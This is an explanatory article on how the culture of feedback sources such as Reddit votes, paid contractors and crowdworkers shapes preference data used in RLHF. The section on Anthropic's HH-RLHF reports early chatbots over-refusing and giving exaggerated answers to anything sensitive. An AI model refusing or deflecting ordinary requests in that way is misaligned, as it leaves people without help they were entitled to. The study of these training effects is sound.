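# How the culture of a feedback source shapes preference data

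## Preference data and the people behind the labels

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two or more responses, and a label marking the response a person preferred. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records late in training. By then a model can already write fluent text, and the records steer it toward the kind of answer people like. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

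A rater is anyone whose choice becomes a label, and a feedback source is the place or arrangement the labels come from, such as a forum or a contractor's workforce. People at a source usually share some idea of what a good reply looks like, which the source's rules and rewards help maintain. This shared idea is the source's platform culture.

### From a choice to a trained model

A rater might compare two responses to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" One advises blotting the stain and dabbing it with cold water and dish soap, and the other suggests buying a red carpet. If the rater picks the first, the resulting record consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

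A preference label carries less information than it seems to. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts preference labels with the labels in a mathematical dataset. Preference labels are judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

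Raters cannot judge everything a model will ever write, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952; it has a long history in ranking sports players. For two responses A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula is

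$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the carpet advice scores 2 and the joke scores 1, the advice has a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the gap between them matters. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the records. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the carpet example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the advice and 1.31 if the rater chose the joke. A vote for the advice widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to 0.27, the probability that the model gave to the joke, while a vote for the joke narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73, the probability that it gave to the advice. After enough records, responses that resemble past winners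 score high.

The last step needs no raters. The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, under a constraint that keeps the language model from straying too far from its starting point. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the same kind of preference pairs. With either method, the finished model will tend to joke if raters tended to pick the joke.

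### Prompts, responses and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a preference dataset into three stages. Somebody supplies a prompt $p$, somebody or something supplies responses $r_A$ and $r_B$ to that prompt, and a rater supplies the label $y$:

$$\Pr(p) \cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p) \cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

A feedback source can affect each of these factors, including the prompts, and not just the label. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families and found that in most of the early projects, the people who judged the responses had also written the prompts. OpenAI instead drew on prompts from its Playground site. When the source is a forum, the prompts are whatever its members post.

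Labels can show a preference for a trait only if the trait differs between the paired responses. If no pair in a dataset sets a joke against a serious answer, the labels can't show whether people prefer jokes, however many labels there are. Movva and colleagues illustrate this with PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that can answer different questions even though their creators gave participants the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. The PRISM team sampled responses from 21 language models, while the Community Alignment team had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values. PRISM's pairs ended up differing mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. Community Alignment's pairs differed in content, such as whether a response brought up environmental issues.

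A trait that predicts which response the raters chose is an expressed preference. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure from Meta. An annotator writes a prompt, reads responses from two variants of the model, picks one according to given criteria, and marks how much better it is on a four-step scale. Meta then excluded from its safety data every case where the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one, on the grounds that people would prefer the safer one. So the final labels also depend on the developer's view of which choices to keep.

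### The source as a hidden variable

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater or the source. Lambert's sample code for a standard reward model takes only the text of the prompt and response, plus a mask that separates real text from padding. Touvron and colleagues also gave their reward models only the prompt and response, although their 2.9 million comparisons came from very different places. About 1.4 million came from Meta's own annotation effort and about a million from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums where members' votes decided which answer counted as better. Smaller sets came from Reddit and from raters working for Anthropic, among others.

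*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives. The source of the feedback is information of this kind. Pooled preference data is like a table of temperatures that mixes Celsius and Fahrenheit but has lost its column of units, so that a reading of 30 could mean a hot day or frost. A rejected joke may mean that the joke was bad, or that people at that source do not want jokes.

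Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A company tunes a college-admissions chatbot on the choices of its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The tuned chatbot therefore mentions the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who needed to hear about it. The raters made no mistakes, but their income shaped their choices and the data did not record it.

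Standard practice assumes that all raters share one underlying reward function, as *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) makes explicit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the assumption as independence across pairs, with "no annotator effects", and concedes that such assumptions often fail in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when groups of raters contradict each other, the fitted scores amount to a vote count among them. Statisticians have extended the formula to include context, but Fang and colleagues omit the effects of individual judges from their survey because much of the theory is still unresolved.

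A reward model trained on preferences from one source can predict preferences from another source poorly. Touvron and colleagues tested SteamSHP-XL, an outside reward model trained largely on Reddit votes. It predicted the preferred response in 75.7% of Reddit pairs but in only 34.2% of pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where guessing would get 50%. In about two-thirds of the harmlessness pairs, it gave the higher score to the response that Anthropic's raters had rejected. Those raters had instructions to prefer responses that did not go along with harmful requests, so the reversal may be due more to the task than to any difference between Redditors and contractors.

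The variable is only partly hidden, though. Prompts in the Reddit set average about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those in Anthropic's helpfulness set average 18. A large reward model could pick up on clues like that. Meta's helpfulness reward model, which learned from a mixture of sources, got 80% of the Reddit pairs and 71% of the Anthropic harmlessness pairs right, and the team saw no damage from the mixing. This is evidence against the most alarming reading of the SteamSHP-XL result. But such clues help most on test pairs that look like the training data, so they are probably less useful when a chatbot user types one short line about a carpet.

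### What "platform culture" bundles together

Four kinds of source are common in public preference data. On forums such as Reddit, members vote on one another's replies, and researchers later turn the votes into labels. Paid contractors, such as those who labeled Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, follow instructions to compare a model's replies. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Studies such as PRISM and Community Alignment recruit participants to judge replies by their own values.

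The word "culture" covers at least five things that can vary separately, so it is imprecise to say only that these places have different cultures.

Preference data depends partly on who provides it. According to Chalkidis, the few early projects that described their raters relied on some 30 to 40 people, the vast majority of them under 35 and highly educated. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind Community Alignment, reports 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Outsiders cannot check even this much for most commercial models. Chalkidis found that developers disclosed far less after 2022 and 2023, and Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

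Raters' expectations of a good reply come closest to culture in the everyday sense, and they are hard to define. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million judgments made for purposes other than research, such as votes, editors' decisions and prizes. They compared how well a model could predict these judgments from criteria stated in words and from the texts themselves. The stated criteria predicted the judgments less well in every field, and community votes were the hardest to capture in words. The gap also tended to grow with the number of judges. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the gap is tacit knowledge, but the pattern fits the familiar experience of forum regulars who know what other members will like, though few of them could write down the rules.

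Raters also differ in what they gain by judging. Community Alignment raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, whereas Reddit voters earn nothing. *Users as Annotators* (2025) contrasts full-time annotators at large companies with ordinary users who compare two replies during other tasks, and proposes estimating how attentive each user is before training on the labels. Influence over the model can also be a motive. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach the system a norm.

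Paid raters who otherwise look alike can work under different instructions. Meta's annotators applied the company's criteria, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Community Alignment's raters also came through a commercial data-labeling platform, but they were instructed to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. According to Lambert, it is still an open question in the field whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

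The last influence on the labels is the interface, which determines what raters see and which answers they can give. LMArena lets raters choose a tie. Some early projects forced a choice by using an eight-point scale with no midpoint, then reduced the ratings to a win or a loss for training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the effect of such design decisions by asking participants to compare short stretches of a game in which a vehicle collects coins on its way to a goal. The game's payoffs never changed, but when the screen also displayed a calculated measure of how good each stretch was, participants' choices moved close to that measure. Rewording the question alone had a weaker effect, significant only in some settings. Judging a driving game is very different from judging a chatbot's replies, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

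In real datasets, the people giving feedback, their expectations, their rewards, their instructions and their screen tend to change together. Reddit and HH-RLHF differ in all five, as well as in their prompts and responses. Even sources of the same kind can differ. Touvron and colleagues noticed that example answers from different annotation vendors led to markedly different models, though these were written answers, not preference labels.

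When two feedback sources differ, the data rarely includes the reason. Movva and colleagues found that a flippant joke raises a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowers it in HH-RLHF. A developer who pools these datasets trains the reward model on both preferences without identifying the source of each, so it is unclear what the model learns about jokes.

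## Forum votes as training labels, from 2019

Members of online forums were voting on one another's replies long before anyone trained a chatbot on those votes. Reddit consists of thousands of topic forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and moderators. Any member can vote a comment up or down, and the site uses the totals to decide which comments to display prominently. These votes gave researchers free judgments on almost every subject. In 2019, Facebook AI Research released an early collection called ELI5, named after the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five. It contained comments and their scores but no preference labels, and converting scores into labels is harder than it looks.

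### From scores to preference pairs

In an early large attempt to use forum votes as training labels, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft Research trained a family of ranking models called DialogRPT, described in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They assembled 133 million pairs of comments from Reddit discussions of 2011 and 2012. They ranked about 41 million of the pairs by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and others by the number of direct replies or the length of the conversation that followed. Both comments in a pair answered the same post or comment, and their scores had to differ by more than a set threshold.

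The model trained on net votes picked the higher-voted comment in 68% of test pairs, while guessing by length alone did so in 53%. The model scored "Me too!" at 0.17 and an offer of a free textbook at 0.61 as replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing).

Gao and colleagues tested whether votes matched what people want from a machine by showing human judges 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with five judges per pair. Net votes tracked the judges' choices best of the three kinds of feedback, but a combination of all three predicted only 63% of those choices. Adding a classifier that recognizes human-sounding replies raised the figure to 79%. Reddit comments are written by people and mostly make sense, so voters had seldom needed to reject the kind of nonsense a 2020 chatbot could produce.

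In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a preference model on public data, including forum votes, then on a much smaller set of pairs for the final task. The public data included 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from about 50 hand-picked subreddits, along with Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism. The first stage helped most when a large model had few pairs for the final task.

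Askell and colleagues got better results when they trained the model to judge the two items in each pair separately, the winner as good and the loser as bad, than when they trained it to rank them. With 500 pairs for the final task, the difference was about 5 percentage points. Their explanation, which bears on culture, is that a ranking learned on one dataset may have to be unlearned on another. A small experiment on synthetic data supported this.

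Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023), a public set of 385,563 pairs of replies from 18 subreddits, for training reward models. They looked for large subreddits where people ask questions, value helpful replies, and stick to matters with some objective basis. In one record from r/askculinary, a cook with ten pounds of raspberries wants to remove the seeds without using tweezers. One reply suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and the other explains how raspberry stains fade from a dress. SHP's successor, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas.

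### Head starts and narrow wins

Comments posted earlier have more time to collect votes. If a comment posted at nine in the morning ends up with 30 points and one posted at noon gets 12, the first may be better, or it may just have had three more hours in front of readers. Stanford researchers therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. If the noon comment has 30 points and the morning comment has 12, the pair goes into the dataset, because the noon comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes.

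Gao and colleagues compared only comments posted within an hour of each other. Askell and colleagues mention no timing rule, so some of their labels may reflect which answer was posted first.

The Stanford rule discards every pair in which the earlier comment won, even when that comment was better. The winning comments that remain all overtook an earlier one, and they may differ from good comments in general.

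Timing rules don't exclude narrow wins. A stricter filter, adopted later, requires the winning comment to have at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival. A pair with 40 upvotes against 15 passes. A pair with 18 against 12 fails because the winner would need 24, and a pair with 8 against 2 fails because the winner has fewer than 10.

The filter is meant to remove vote splits that chance could easily produce. If 30 people tossed coins to choose between two comments, they would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 12 about 36% of the time. With 55 people, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about 0.1% of the time. Real voters don't choose between two comments like this, so these figures are only a guide. But the filter also accepts a split of 10 to 5, and coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

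Stanford's own tests support using some such cutoff. A model trained only on r/askculinary pairs in which one score was at least twice the other, with no more than five pairs per post, did better on most test pairs than one trained on everything.

Lin and Wei (2026) point out in *CommunityBench* that Reddit releases only the net score of a comment, so 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes look the same as 100 and 95. A floor of 10 therefore removes comments that divided a large audience along with comments that hardly anyone read. *VPO* (Vote-based Preference Optimization, 2024) uses the vote counts to estimate how likely people are to prefer each reply, and trains toward that probability instead of discarding close calls. In the simplest version of this idea, 18 against 12 becomes a 60% preference for the first reply, rather than treating the first reply as the certain winner.

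### What an upvote measures

SHP's labels are meant to reflect how helpful a reply is, but nobody tells Reddit's voters to judge helpfulness. One thread in the dataset begins with a baker who cut the sugar in a cheesecake from 347 grams to 190 and asks whether anybody else does this. It's hard to say what a helpful answer to that question would be. One person replied, "I want to taste everything in my dessert, not just sugar." An upvote on that reply mostly means the voter doesn't like very sweet desserts either.

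Most voters are also onlookers who never asked the question. Stack Exchange partly makes up for this by letting the asker accept one answer, and Askell and colleagues built that into their scores:

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 15 scores 4. Acceptance by the asker adds one point, about as much as doubling the votes. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes therefore scores higher than an unaccepted one with 10, by 4 to 3, although more onlookers liked the other. Spangher and colleagues go further and treat acceptance and votes as different kinds of judgment. In their dataset, acceptance represents a gatekeeper's decision, like an editor's, while votes represent a community's taste, which is the only kind of judgment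 in Reddit scores.

A downvote can mean different things on different forums. *SHP-2* includes Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, on the grounds that they were probably wrong and therefore useful for training. It excludes Reddit comments with negative scores because they were more likely to be toxic.

Votes also influence later votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social influence bias* with a randomized experiment on an unnamed news site. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the site resembled Reddit, and the team randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Because the comments were chosen at random, they were on average no better or worse than the others, so any difference in later votes came from the altered ratings.

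Artificially raising ratings made positive votes 32% more likely and increased final ratings by 25% on average. Artificially lowering ratings had no such lasting effect because users corrected them. The effect of raising them varied by topic and came partly from changed opinions and partly from more people voting.

An average lift of 25% from herding would turn a score of 12 into 15. That is enough to decide a close pair but far too little to create a twofold gap between equally good comments, so the stricter filter should remove most labels caused by typical herding. Some comments will have received a much larger boost, however, and on Reddit a high score also moves a comment to a more prominent position. The timing rule helps only with early leads. Stanford's documentation warns that SHP may not predict what people would choose if they voted without seeing the score.

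The same documentation lists two further limits. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more accurate one, since most comments cite no sources. The creators name r/AskHistorians as an exception because its moderators are strict and expect sources.

### What different communities reward

If users of all subreddits had the same tastes, these problems would add noise to a single standard of quality. Some tastes do seem nearly universal. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) collected 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all in the top 5% of their subreddit by score. They showed GPT-4o each comment and the one it replied to, and asked for up to three traits that might explain the votes. They grouped these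 traits into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

Only a few values appeared in at least three-quarters of the subreddits. GPT-4o found humor in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Being relatable was almost as widespread. Most other values appeared in fewer than 20 subreddits.

Goyal and colleagues extracted values only from successful comments, so this doesn't show that jokes win votes. If unsuccessful comments are just as funny, humor makes no difference. Two people also checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels and confirmed 77% of them. In DialogRPT's data, comments containing "lol" or "funny" tended to get fewer votes than competing comments, but those words are more typical of people reacting to a joke than of people making one.

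Goyal and colleagues compared the friendliness of high-scoring and low-scoring comments. They used existing models to rate how supportive, agreeable and polite each comment was, and combined the ratings into one measure. In about four-fifths of subreddits, friendlier comments were less likely to score highly. They were more likely to score highly in a few subreddits, such as r/aww, which is for cute animals.

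GPT-4o offered no traits for 135 comments, judging that they did not deserve their votes. Many were insulting, off-topic or politically divisive. Goyal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback taught GPT-4o to avoid such material. The voters and the people whose feedback trained GPT-4o apparently disagreed about these comments.

In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance would react to the same comment, which a list of popular traits can't show. They trained one set of models to measure traits such as formality. They also fine-tuned DialogRPT separately for each subreddit to predict a comment's net votes. Then they had a language model rewrite real comments at five levels of a trait, such as from very casual to very formal, without changing the content. If changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the predicted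 score from 2 to 5, they attribute the gain of 3 to formality.

The results differed even between closely related forums. Members of r/askscience favored serious and supportive comments. Voters valued supportiveness less in r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience where people give absurd answers to scientific questions. In 2021, some members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profanity and risky trades, left to found r/wallstreetbetsnew. Over time, voters in the new forum came to value support more and humor less, while those in r/wallstreetbets shifted in the opposite direction.

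Park and colleagues also followed people who posted in more than one forum. Regulars of r/wallstreetbets wrote more politely and formally when they commented in r/stocks. The same people adapt to the forum they are in, so a forum's culture is more than its members' demographics. This evidence is about how people write, and they may vote more consistently across forums. The vote results also depend on a model's predictions for rewritten comments that no member saw.

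In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 45 subreddits and 19 attributes. Nine attributes concern style and manner, such as verbosity, sarcasm and empathy. The other ten are psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values, such as tradition, security and achievement.

Their method has three steps. A large language model first rewrites comments so that only one attribute changes, producing, say, a mildly sarcastic and a very sarcastic version of the same remark. For each attribute, a small model then learns from these pairs to tell which version has more of it. Finally, a preference model reads a post and a comment, takes in the output of all 19 small models, and learns how much weight each deserves in that context. The weight of attribute $i$ is

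$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_i$ is a relevance score computed from the attribute and the text. The 19 weights add up to 1, so an attribute can gain weight only at the expense of others. Averaging them over a subreddit's comments gives a profile of that subreddit.

In r/AskHistorians, verbosity and stimulation mattered most, and directness mattered less than in any other community. In r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following a bad order exactly, sarcasm and directness mattered most. In r/femalefashionadvice, hedonism and tradition mattered most.

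A high weight shows that an attribute helps predict votes, but not whether members like or dislike it. Li and colleagues therefore checked the direction separately for some attributes. Longer comments tended to win in r/AskHistorians, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. The profiles match what visitors to these forums would expect, though each attribute explains little on its own.

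The accuracy figures also suggest that these preferences are local. GPT-4o, with no training on the communities' votes, picked the preferred comment in 58% of pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on those votes reached 81%, and *PrefPalette* reached 85%. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from learning the communities' votes, and relatively little from the 19 attributes. On comments from January 2023, just after the training period, *PrefPalette*'s accuracy fell to 69%, so some of what it had learned was evidently tied to a particular time.

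Lin and Wei tested general-purpose models on a far wider range of forums, using 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model read a description of a community and chose the reply its members had preferred, from about four options on average. The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models did worse on small communities than on popular ones. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

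In another test, models were given the distribution of a community's preferences over several replies and had to pick the community from a list. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. Communities' votes must therefore differ enough to be recognizable, even though GPT-4o could seldom predict the winning reply.

### Choosing subreddits means weighting them

Since subreddits reward different things, a preference dataset built from Reddit depends on which ones its creators include and how many pairs each supplies. Let $w_s$ be the share of the relevant pairs that come from subreddit $s$, and $p_s$ the share of those pairs in which the reply with some trait won. In the pooled data, the trait wins at a rate of

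$$\sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

Suppose sarcastic replies win 70% of comparisons in one subreddit and 20% in another. Sarcasm wins 60% of the pooled comparisons if the first subreddit supplies four-fifths of them, but only 30% if the second does. Changing the mix of subreddits therefore reverses the dataset's overall preference, even though no voter has changed their mind.

The two cooking subreddits in SHP, r/askculinary and r/askbaking, supply a quarter of all pairs, about 28 times as many as r/AskHistorians, which supplies less than 1%. r/asksciencefiction, where people discuss fictional worlds as if they were real, contributes more than twice as many pairs as r/askscience.

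These proportions depend partly on how busy the threads are, and probably no one chose them deliberately. A post with $n$ comments can yield up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five comments make at most 10 pairs and 50 make up to 1,225. For this reason, Stanford collected at most 50 comments per post, and it recommends that users of the dataset also limit the pairs they take from each post.

Researchers looking for good subreddits have chosen quite different ones. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic restricted their Reddit data to the subreddits they believed had the highest quality. Stanford's researchers also aimed for quality, but only four of their 18 subreddits appear on Anthropic's list: r/explainlikeimfive, r/changemyview, r/askscience and r/AskHistorians. Anthropic's list also includes r/Showerthoughts and r/WritingPrompts, which would hardly meet Stanford's requirement that replies have an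 objective basis. A claim about what "Reddit" prefers can therefore depend on which dataset it is based on.

A reward model can use a question's topic, among other clues, to identify which community a pair came from. Stanford found that a single model trained on all 18 subreddits correctly predicted 72% to 73% of preferences overall, and between 65% and 80% on individual subreddits. But Stanford also warns that a model trained on r/askculinary will do poorly on r/askcarguys, although the change of topic may explain that as much as any change of norms.

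A question's topic doesn't show which community's preferences apply when communities share a subject but want different kinds of answers. Someone who asks a chatbot why the sky is blue could have posted the same question in r/askscience or the parody forum r/shittyaskscience.

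## Paid contractors and their instructions, from 2020

Developers can tell the raters they hire what to reward, which they can't do with Reddit's voters. In 2020, OpenAI used paid raters to train a model to summarize text. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were paying people to compare a chatbot's different replies to the same request, which could be almost anything. Their papers from that year describe the work in unusual detail.

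### Recruitment, screening and pay

Most developers find raters through an intermediary, then decide which ones to keep. Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk are marketplaces for short online tasks, Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI supplies workers to AI companies.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers on roughly 75% of the flags and rankings, and whose written replies scored about 6 out of 7.

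A test like this selects for similarity to the researchers as well as for skill, because a careful candidate with different standards would have done badly. Those who passed received training and detailed written instructions, and they could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

Clients keep checking workers after the work begins, often by planting items with an obvious answer to catch people who aren't reading. On Prolific they can also restrict a task to workers whose previous clients approved everything they submitted. Workers who depend on that approval have a reason to give the answer they think the client wants, even if they disagree with it. It's hard to tell how often this happens, because a sincere label looks the same as a guess at the client's wishes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect the instructions, who gave them, and the fact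 that the work was paid.

How workers are paid also matters. Anthropic found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where it paid per task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

### OpenAI's 40 contractors

For each prompt, an InstructGPT contractor saw four to nine outputs. They scored each output from 1 to 7, marked problems such as invented facts, and then ranked the whole set. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

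When contractors judged the same outputs, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed among themselves about as often (73%) in the 2020 summarization project.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the preferences were specific to these 40 people. They hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of its labels for training. The new group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original contractors did, so agreement apparently didn't depend on the screening.

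In a separate experiment, the researchers divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose choices were used in training.

A loss of less than three percentage points is the best early evidence that the preferences of one group of raters carry over to another group. But everyone in the five groups had passed the same screening and worked on the same kinds of prompts, with the same guidelines and interface. People may broadly want the same things from a chatbot, or shared instructions may lead different people to the same choices. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that they trained the model on the preferences of a particular group of labelers and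 researchers.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic gave its raters far less guidance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked one. Later researchers have used the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, heavily.

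The workers held conversations with a model. At each turn they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose whom to keep from this group mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. It didn't select them on the quality of their labels.

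Bai and colleagues later compared researchers' and crowdworkers' labels on about 320 examples and called the agreement poor, at only about 63%, where guessing would produce 50%. The figure isn't strictly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among contractors on different material.

The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did, although the model was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. A plausible explanation is that the workers shared a standard but applied it inconsistently, and the model averaged out some of their errors. The labels are hard to predict. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the text of HH-RLHF, and none reached 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

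For the harmlessness half of the dataset, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, then picked the more harmful of its two replies. The other reply counted as the better one in training. The labels therefore don't record which reply anyone would have liked to receive.

Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, the data rarely showed a good response to a persistent troublemaker. The reward model learned what replies should avoid, and a flat refusal was enough to avoid it. Many early versions of the chatbot gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped the chatbot would act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to change the person's mind. They attributed the problem partly to their decision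 to have workers select the worse reply.

### Meta's weekly batches

Meta collected labels for its Llama 2 chatbots in weekly batches. Each batch helped train a better reward model and then a better chatbot, whose replies annotators judged next. Without fresh labels, the reward model would have had to score replies unlike any it had learned from.

Once a chatbot stops making gross mistakes, raters have to choose on smaller differences, such as tone.

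Meta used its annotators' four-step grades, which ran from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure, to add a margin $m$ to the reward model's penalty:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

In the wine-stain example, when the vote is for the advice, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta used large margins for clear preferences and small margins for slight ones.

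The grades also show that some labels carry little information. Meta's helpfulness reward model, tested on Meta's own helpfulness data, predicted 80.7% of the choices that annotators had marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those in the lowest grade. Anthropic also recorded the strength of each preference, but used it only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

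### Filling the gaps in the guidelines

Written instructions can be quite specific. OpenAI told its contractors that an output shouldn't ramble or take "football" to mean the American game. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good output would say that she didn't. For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to imagine that the output came from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This is itself a cultural standard, since a customer assistant is polite and keeps to the subject, which users of many subreddits would find dull.

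Preference data depends on the order of the priorities in the instructions as well as on which priorities are listed. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two outputs in opposite orders in the two phases without changing their mind.

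Raters have to interpret even a clear rule, and the model learns from their interpretation. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result accurately. The pumpkin would most likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they partly caused such answers by telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Contractors may have rewarded outputs that sounded humble, even when the question had an obvious answer.

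When the guidelines combine several goals into one question, raters have to decide how to trade them off. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared this approach with asking about each goal separately. Crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed with one another 61.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.0% when the question was only about helpfulness and to 66.5% when it was only about safety. Crowdworkers also agreed more with the researchers when the goals were separated. Some of the disagreement in paid labels therefore comes from combining goals in one question, and better-matched raters wouldn't remove it.

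### Confidence is easier to see than accuracy

A rater can tell at a glance whether a reply is fluent, polite and long enough, but checking its facts may take ten minutes. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured what raters overlook. They asked one group of Prolific workers to mark whether replies contained any of ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same replies from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

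Refusing a reasonable request lowered a reply's rating the most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented material in the prompt lowered it much less. Agreement was also high on refusals, at 0.94 out of 1, and lowest on factual errors, at 0.64. The workers gave lower ratings to planted replies that belonged to a different prompt over 97% of the time, so simple carelessness doesn't explain this pattern.

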